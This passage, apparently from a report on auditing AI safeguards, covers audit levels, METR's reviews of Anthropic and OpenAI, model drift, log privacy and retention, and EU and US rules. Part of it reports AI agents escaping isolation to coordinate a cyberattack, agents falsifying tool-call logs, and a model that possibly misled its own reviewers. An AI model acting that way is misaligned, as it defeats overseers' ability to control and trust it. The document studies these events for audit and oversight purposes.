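Readers of the auditor's findings need to know how much the auditor checked and how much it accepted from the bank without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point |
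| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

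An audit in which the bank supplies its rules and logs and the auditor checks that they agree would probably belong at AAL-1. Seeded violations, interviews and log hashes held outside the bank would make the auditor less reliant on the bank's word and bring the audit closer to AAL-2. An audit of only the phishing rule would still fall short, since AAL-2 also requires a view of the whole company. The top level is much harder to reach, because the auditor would have to rule out that the bank had built a second, unguarded route to the model and kept it out of every record.

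Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider whole organisations to avoid what they call abstraction errors, which are conclusions about an entire system drawn from checking one component. A bank's phishing detector can pass every test while the bank's marketing department uses the same model without it. The risk depends on how software, hardware and management work together, and a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

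They also set out conditions for independence. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships with the company and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement should stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which the companies in the White House Accord will be tempted to do when they hire theirs. Auditors should also choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. The company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. An accreditation scheme and a body modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies would monitor the auditors.

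Deciding who pays the auditor is the hardest of these problems. An auditor who depends on the bank for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have their own interest in the growth of auditing.

### Reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

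The best-known recent reviews of leading AI companies were narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues describe. One covered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, as The Next Web noted. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models and where that monitoring falls short.

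Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

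Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that auditors need non-public material. But the reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the document, so they still had only the company's description of its monitoring, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Testing the monitoring directly gives a different kind of evidence. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

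Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a later assessment, METR had much more access, including a private version of the document and extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from models automating AI research were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

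The other case was an inquiry into an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, while the company was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

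The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking classifiers for the tests. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

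The researchers could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method could miss related activity that lacked those signs. After the researchers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

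They then checked whether this set was complete by picking 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can only just support such a figure. If the researchers had traced every message, the lower limit at 95% confidence would be 97%, and if they had failed to trace two, it would be about 94%. The bank's auditor could use the same method by taking 100 refusals from the web server's record and looking for each one in the detector's log.

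METR also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases it found were small and obvious. An auditor can't simply trust a log that the system under investigation could write to.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers caught those errors but expect that others remain, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. If the bank's auditor has a language model read the 3,000 conversations, a person should also read some of them, including some that the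 model labeled harmless.

The inquiry also shows that refusing payment doesn't remove every pressure. METR took no fee, but its researchers write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions it doesn't point out removed nothing important to those conclusions. Goyal and colleagues cite the short visit, the fixed questions and the right to redact as signs that outside auditors' authority is still unsettled.

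### When an audit expires

The bank doesn't fully control how long the auditor's findings stay true. Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, for example by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In both cases, the bank may keep using the same model name, and the change may not show in the replies.

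Facchini tested models as investment advisers and, a year later, gave the same 5,400 prompts to the one original model still available. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The overall pattern had changed significantly, though no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable change. Auditors can't tell from the outputs whether the provider had changed how it delivered the model or replaced the model without announcing it.

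The preference for elite universities appeared in every model in the main comparison, so an auditor could reasonably expect to find it in the next model. A safeguard's error rates are less likely to stay the same when the model changes. Shire and Kim found that some model updates multiplied their probes' false alarms.

Facchini also examined the documentation and contracts of six companies. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. No contract guaranteed a stable model. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep a fixed version unchanged, but the promise excludes safety filters. On 1 July 2026, it redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter, a change that an auditor tracking only the weights would have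 missed.

Facchini proposes that providers identify the model version in every response and that changes to the model, not a fixed calendar, determine when to repeat an audit. For the bank's rule, different changes affect different findings:

| What changes | Findings that lapse | How to renew them |
|---|---|---|
| The model, or how the provider delivers it | True and false positive rates | Repeat the seeded tests and label a new sample of ordinary conversations |
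| The detector | The same rates, and the tests of every concept | Repeat the tests for all concepts, since retraining can alter any of them |
| The threshold | True and false positive rates | Recalculate them from the stored scores of conversations that people have already labelled |
| The rule or its formula | The comparison of text and formula, and both rates | Compare them again and apply the new formula to the stored scores |
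| The bank's customers or products | Both rates on real traffic | Label a new sample |
| The logging software | The finding that the log was complete | Trace a new sample of refusals from the web server to the log |

Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, additional reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring of everything that changes quickly. The bank could do part of the monitoring by rerunning the 300 seeded requests every night. A shift in the scores would reveal an unannounced change even if every verdict stayed the same. The auditor should keep other requests secret for later tests.

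A bank that runs its own copy of an open model decides when the model changes. When a provider controls the updates, the auditor has to date each finding and name the versions it covers. If the provider updates the model on 20 March and nobody repeats the tests, the measured error rates apply only to the first 19 days of the month.

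## Who may see the rules and the logs

The bank's auditor signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. Customers, academic researchers and other banks sign no such agreement, so the bank has to decide what to show them. It could publish one part of the phishing safeguard and hold back another, because each part helps different people and carries different risks.

| Part of the safeguard | Who gains from seeing it | Who could misuse it |
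|---|---|---|
| Policy text in ordinary words | Customers, who can learn what the bank forbids and dispute a refusal | Fraudsters, though they already expect a bank to forbid phishing |
| Executable rule: the formula and its window | Researchers, who can look for mistakes, and other banks, which can copy it | Fraudsters, who learn which conditions must hold together |
| Detector and threshold | Researchers, who can measure error rates | Fraudsters, who can test messages in private, and competitors, who save the cost of training |
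| Record of triggers | Customers, for their own entries; auditors, for a sample; the public, for totals | Anyone who wants to pry into customers' lives |

### Arguments over publishing the rules

Publishing the rule helps customers make the right complaint. For example, the customer who wanted her solicitor to click on a link to the survey report could see that her email fits the phishing rule and ask the bank to change the rule. If she can't read the rule, she can only say that the refusal seems wrong, and a reviewer who checks the detector will find nothing to fix.

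Outsiders can also find flaws in rules they can read. Because Rozenfeld and colleagues published GAVEL's phishing formula, anyone can work out that it would block help with a CV. A bank that kept the same formula secret would probably have learned of the problem from customer complaints.

Once somebody has corrected a rule, other companies can use the correction. GAVEL's workflow also lets an owner combine public example texts with private ones, so the bank could use the community's examples of threats and add its own examples of mortgage fraud without releasing them. OpenAI has shared a whole detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, which others may modify. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, OpenAI developed it with partners to improve open safety tools.

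A published rule gives fraudsters some idea of what to avoid. Keeping it secret offers only partial protection, because anyone with an account can learn roughly what the assistant refuses by asking it. But each attempt leaves a record at the bank, which may notice the pattern. A fraudster with a copy of the detector could practise without leaving a record, so the bank has a much better reason to withhold the detector than the policy text.

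Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing a four-concept formula, because no competitor would pay much for it. The detector and its training examples cost more to produce. Some rules are confidential because they contain sensitive information. If the bank told its assistant not to discuss an unannounced merger, for example, publishing that rule would reveal the merger.

Network security has used both public and restricted rules. Defenders have shared Snort and YARA rules for decades, although attackers can read them too. Rozenfeld and colleagues credit this sharing with spreading protection across organisations. Cisco, which maintains Snort, restricts its newest rules to paying subscribers for 30 days, then gives them free to registered users. The delay probably helps Cisco's income more than it keeps the rules secret, since an attacker could subscribe.

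This experience shows that public rules can remain useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks got past them because somebody had read them. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because rewording a request takes a fraudster almost no effort, whereas rebuilding malicious software can take real work. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test against people who deliberately avoid a rule's concepts and left this to future work. Until someone runs those tests, the bank could reasonably publish the policy text, show the formula to outside researchers, and let only auditors see the detector and threshold.

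### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

The best-known public documents from AI companies belong in none of the table's four rows. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describe how each company wants its models to behave. They don't set out the configured rules of the safeguards around those models. Someone who reads that a model should refuse a request can't tell whether a classifier would stop the reply if the model failed to refuse. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the text behind its weapons classifiers, which is a separate document.)

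The companies describe their classifiers mostly in general terms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. A user can learn from this list what kinds of tools OpenAI uses, but not which one stopped a particular message or what rule it applied.

OpenAI has been more open about the quality of one detector. It compared the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model with the internal model it uses for similar work. The two had F1 scores of 82.9% and 82.8% on one public test, and 79.3% and 81.3% on another. Outsiders can therefore study a detector about as good as OpenAI's own on these tests, but they can't reproduce OpenAI's decisions without the policies it gives the internal model.

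### The EU's public record of moderation decisions

The largest experiment in publishing trigger records comes from online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law, a platform that restricts a user's content must give the user a clear and specific "statement of reasons". It must also file a copy, without personal data, in a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

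Platforms' early statements often gave little specific information about their decisions. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping, which filed more than half, described the facts of the case with the same standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok used one short sentence saying only that it had acted on its own initiative. Facebook cited the same section of its terms of service every time. Platforms left the field for a link to the rule empty in 99.9% of statements.

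A user who reads "violation of section 3.2" doesn't know which part of her post broke the rule, so she has little to base an appeal on. Platforms can give more specific reasons at scale. AliExpress filed detailed explanations for 173,292 items it judged illegal, although most were in Chinese. If the bank followed Facebook's approach, it would answer every refused customer with "violation of our acceptable use policy", even if it had logged the rule and the concepts.

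The form itself may encourage vagueness. Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements were based on the platform's own terms rather than on law, yet platforms use the form to sort decisions into 17 broad categories, most of them types of harm. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that one category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with other categories. A post that breaks a platform's ban on nudity also violates its terms, so both the specific label and the catch-all apply.

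Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 match the written policies of 31 services to the categories, and 21.4% of the labels it assigned were the catch-all. This is weak evidence, because a person who checked 75 passages agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels. The overlap in the form is more convincing, since anyone can see it by reading the form. The database leaves out the posts for privacy, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the label.

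The statements are also hard to reconcile with the summary reports that the same companies publish, which have had to follow a common format since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in that format with the 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and the two columns should roughly match.

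| Platform | Statements in the EU database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

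YouTube filed about one statement for every 176 actions it reported. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether such gaps come from errors, different ways of counting or different readings of the law. Their comparison also misses any action that a platform left out of both sources. All eight platforms had some problems. X, for example, marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X had acted on the same day that users posted the content.

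Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that even accurate counts would be a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. The bank could truthfully announce that its phishing rule had fired 895 times in a month when only 95 of those conversations were phishing. The new summary reports include error rates, but these also need careful reading. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate and had a recall of 0.15%, meaning it caught about one violation in 670. Both figures can be true if only about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, because a system that missed nearly all of those would still be right about the rest. The low recall could also be a reporting error, since YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements.

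Researchers disagree about how much the database has achieved. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, conclude that it falls short of its aims because its design omits data that outsiders need to scrutinise decisions. *Trading nuance for scale?* argues that the database is a useful tool for researchers and civil society despite its shortcomings. The gap at YouTube supports both views. The record was badly incomplete, but outsiders could discover this because they had two public sources to compare. Calls for verification assume, as Zornetta (2026) describes, that summary reports can guide public policy only if someone can reliably check them.

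A similar register for language models would need a compulsory field for the exact rule and its version, which software could fill in from the log. Trujillo and colleagues suggest hashing the files and running automatic checks before platforms publish their reports. To find missing statements, someone would still have to compare the register with an independent count.

### When the name of a concept is sensitive

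The EU database protects users by leaving out their posts. Leaving posts out of GAVEL's log would protect users less, because some of the concept names are themselves sensitive, such as "LGBTQ+", "ethnoracial identity", "electoral politics" and "personal information".

Suppose a customer tells the mortgage assistant that she is buying a house with her wife. The detector might give "LGBTQ+" a high score, even though no rule fires and the assistant answers normally. If the bank saved every concept's peak score for its auditor, an employee could also sort each month's conversations, about 100,000 of them, by their "LGBTQ+" score.

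The label describes a topic, which may not apply to the customer personally. Another customer with the same score might have been asking on behalf of her son, or the detector might have been wrong. A thief or a nosy colleague may ignore these possibilities, and a wrong guess about someone's private life can do as much harm as a right one. A record of a trigger can also wrongly link a victim of abuse to hate speech. GAVEL's rule against anti-LGBTQ content could fire when someone pastes in abuse she has received and asks for help with a reply.

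The bank's best protection is to record less. Its phishing rule uses only four of the 23 concepts, so if the bank has no other rules, it can discard the other 19 scores immediately. An auditor then couldn't use old conversations to test a future rule about one of those concepts, but that seems a small loss for a mortgage assistant. The bank would have to keep the "personal information" score because the phishing rule uses it. It should also store that score separately from the passage that caused it, since the passage may be someone's date of birth.

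Replacing a concept's name with its hash doesn't protect anyone, because there are only 23 names and anyone who gets the log can hash them all and see which one matches. Even a full pattern of 23 yes-or-no entries has only 2²³ possibilities (about 8.4 million), which an ordinary laptop could try in seconds. Customer numbers have the same weakness. The bank can mix a secret key into each hash and store the key elsewhere, but whoever holds the key can still recover the original values, so this limits access to the data without making it anonymous.

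Hashes are more useful for protecting privacy in a tamper-evident log. If the bank put concept scores directly into its hash chain, it couldn't delete them later without breaking the chain. It can instead store the scores and the text separately and put only a hash in the chain, computed from them and a long random number. When the bank deletes the scores and the text, it also deletes the random number, so nobody can test guesses about what the entry contained. The chain still passes every check, and an auditor can confirm that the entry existed but can no longer read its details.

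Totals reveal much less than individual entries, though small totals can still identify people. A report that a branch's customers set off the racism rule once in March might let the branch's staff guess who it was. The bank can merge small counts into larger groups, but it also has to compare its reports. If one gives 14 triggers for all customers and another gives 13 for customers without a business account, one trigger came from a business customer.

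For everything else, the bank can give people different levels of access:

- a refused customer sees the rule, her own conversation and how to appeal, but not the score, which a fraudster could use to refine a message;
- a reviewer sees flagged conversations one at a time;
- the auditor sees a sample under a duty of secrecy;
- the public sees totals, with the share that reviewers confirmed.

Some companies already restrict their own staff's access. At Microsoft, authorised employees need a team manager's approval and a secured workstation to read flagged prompts from its Azure OpenAI service. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers for some business customers' conversations, and a record of each access that the reviewers can't alter. An auditor should also ask for that record, to check whether anyone had read conversations without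 a reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give outsiders redacted reports of their findings and give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

### How long to keep conversations

Deleting data protects customers from future leaks, but it also destroys evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated retention periods depend on the product and on whether a classifier has flagged the conversation.

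| Product | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service for developers, by default | Logs that may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for business customers who previously had no retention | Prompts and replies | 30 days, or longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
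| Anthropic's consumer products, flagged conversations | Prompts and replies | Up to 2 years |
| The same flagged conversations | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |

The first row comes from OpenAI's documentation for developers and the last two from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

If the bank deleted every conversation after 30 days, an auditor who came once a year could read only the last month's conversations. The auditor would do better to draw a sample every month, label it before the bank deletes the text, and keep only the labels.

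Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for business customers in June 2026, arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models under this rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company changed course within three months. It announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system was ready.

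OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had described a similar design, called Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored conversations. When they find one, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversation, for example to appeal. There are exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images for human review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

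Letting customers choose which conversations to share is much better for confidentiality, but it makes the classifier harder to audit. Customers have more reason to share a false alarm than a conversation in which they were planning fraud. If OpenAI estimated its error rate from the conversations customers shared, false alarms would look more common than they are. An auditor would need customers to agree in advance to a review of a random sample of alerts, perhaps by their own staff or a third party.

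Under Anthropic's retention periods for flagged consumer conversations, a conversation may be deleted after two years while its score remains for up to five more. If the bank did the same, a customer's file could still contain "phishing, 0.92" after the bank had deleted the harmless email that would have cleared her. The bank should delete the score when it deletes the text, or at least keep the reviewer's verdict with the score.

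## What laws and voluntary commitments require

So far the bank has chosen for itself what to log about its phishing rule and how long to keep the logs. As of December 2026, the main AI laws and commitments in the European Union and the United States allow this. They mostly cover systems that help decide who gets things like a job or a loan, and companies that train the largest models. The bank falls into neither group, because it buys its model and its assistant only answers questions about mortgages.

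### What the EU's AI Act requires in a log

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets much heavier requirements for "high-risk" systems than for others. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need for their own monitoring. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system.

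The Act lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant.

If the bank's assistant were high-risk, the log should probably include each time its phishing rule was triggered, because those events show someone trying to misuse the system. It is less clear whether the log should include the change of threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. If the bank had declared in advance that thresholds might vary between 0.3 and 0.95, it could argue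 that the change doesn't qualify, although the change might still be relevant to monitoring.

Article 12 doesn't mention the text of a rule, the threshold, the concept scores or protection against tampering. A bank could perhaps comply by logging only a time and the word "refused" for each trigger, but the auditor could answer almost none of their questions from such a log.

### How long companies must keep logs

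Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, and deployers have the same duty under Article 26. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

A six-month minimum is short for an annual audit. If this were the only minimum that applied, the bank could lawfully delete its March entries before an auditor arrived in January.

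Both duties also cover only logs under the company's control. The bank offers the assistant under its own name, so it would be the system's provider as well as its deployer. But if the company that supplies the model also runs the phishing detector, the trigger entries are on the supplier's machines. The bank doesn't control those entries, and the supplier isn't the mortgage assistant's provider, so it's unclear whether either company would have to keep them. Article 25 of the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the bank needs, and a recent amendment allows fines for breaking this requirement. The agreement could settle who keeps the entries.

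### When the duties begin

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons stated in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

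Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption might not last long for a chatbot, because providers often replace the underlying model. But the regulation doesn't specify whether a new model, a retrained detector or a new threshold counts as a significant change, and a company that wants to avoid the logging duty has a reason to call every change minor.

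### Which chatbots fall outside

Most customer-service chatbots will never have these duties. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists uses such as marking exams, choosing job candidates and assessing asylum applications, but not chatbots as such. The closest entry for the bank is assessing people's creditworthiness, which has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, systems that a lender uses exclusively for customer service or marketing fall outside the credit category. The bank's assistant would therefore not be high-risk as long as it only answers questions. If it started estimating which customers could repay a loan, its use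 would no longer be exclusively customer service, and the bank would probably have to log its operation.

A system on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence the decision. A provider who relies on this exception must document the reasoning before release and register the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, and auditors should ask for it too.

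DLA Piper (2026) notes that many companies market general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment, and that under the European Commission's draft guidelines they may not be able to avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk class by excluding those uses in their terms of service. The guidelines aren't law, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, and reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026 (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026).

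### What the Commission can demand

The postponement didn't affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build chatbots. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Commission's AI Office would still take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and require changes. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

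These powers concern the model and its provider's duties. An evaluation might show that the model writes convincing phishing emails, but it wouldn't normally cover the rule the bank added to stop them.

The July amendment also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a model company offers under its own name. The Office can:

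- order the company to give it access to the system and explain how it works;
- order the company to keep data and documents;
- enter its premises, copy records and question staff;
- appoint outside auditors to help it.

A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. An order to keep records could be especially useful in investigating a safeguard, since a company might otherwise delete the evidence after 30 days. But the Office can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act. If a chatbot isn't high-risk, the Act requires little beyond telling people they are talking to a machine, so an order might not cover a log of phishing triggers.

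The bank's assistant falls outside this arrangement in any case, because another company made the model. A national authority would supervise it instead.

### Outside evaluators in the code of practice

Model providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those that could pose risks to society as a whole. Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

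The code also provides for outside evaluators to study models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. This is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. It is less helpful for checking whether the safeguards worked in a given month, which requires the version customers used and records of when its safeguards were triggered.

The main risks the code covers are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An ordinary phishing email from a mortgage assistant wouldn't be serious enough to count among them.

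### Technical standards for logs

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. For logging, the obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, which reached public draft in 2025. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, it still described the standards as late.

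The Commission must also publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on how providers should monitor systems after release. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin. A bank designing its log now would be wise to record more than Article 12 seems to require, because it can't recover an unrecorded threshold later.

A general logging standard may not specify how to name a rule, a threshold or a concept, and the IETF drafts on agent records are only proposals. The bank and its model provider will therefore probably have to agree on their own format.

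### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't cover the bank, but it might cover the bank's model provider.

A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to check this work. The law doesn't require it to hire an auditor or to publish the rules and thresholds of its classifiers, but it forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. If a developer promised in its framework that a classifier covered all traffic and the classifier didn't, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million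 per violation. Because specific promises are easier to enforce, companies have a reason to write vague ones.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
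- the developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most safeguard failures would cause far less harm. For example, for nearly a year, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not cover contractors' chats. A gap like that would be reportable only if it contributed to an event on the list, so the bank's provider might not have to report turning off every phishing rule for a month.

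A narrow definition is defensible because regulators who received a report of every missed phishing email would soon stop reading them. But under such a definition, the state learns about a broken safeguard only after serious harm or an unusually alarming deception. A duty to report long outages of important safeguards would produce few reports and could reveal problems earlier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and applies to similar companies. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Although the department also regulates banks, the Act doesn't require a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model to log when the chatbot's safeguards are triggered.

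### Bills in Congress

Bills in Congress would go further on outside testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that companies would have to take part in before deploying the most advanced systems. Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessments and set up a committee to recommend qualifications for assessors.

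Neither bill is about logging a company's own rules, and both are unlikely to pass soon. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump opposed federal legislation. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The White House Accord

For now, the closest thing to a national audit requirement in the United States is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

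The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is much the same as what an audit of a safeguard assesses.

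The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to these, as Stan reported:

| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To adopt minimum company standards for the controls and, if it can, have a board committee review whether it is keeping to the Accord |

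The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. The auditors have no deadline for starting or finishing their work, and they are due to be in place a month before the standards they would presumably check.

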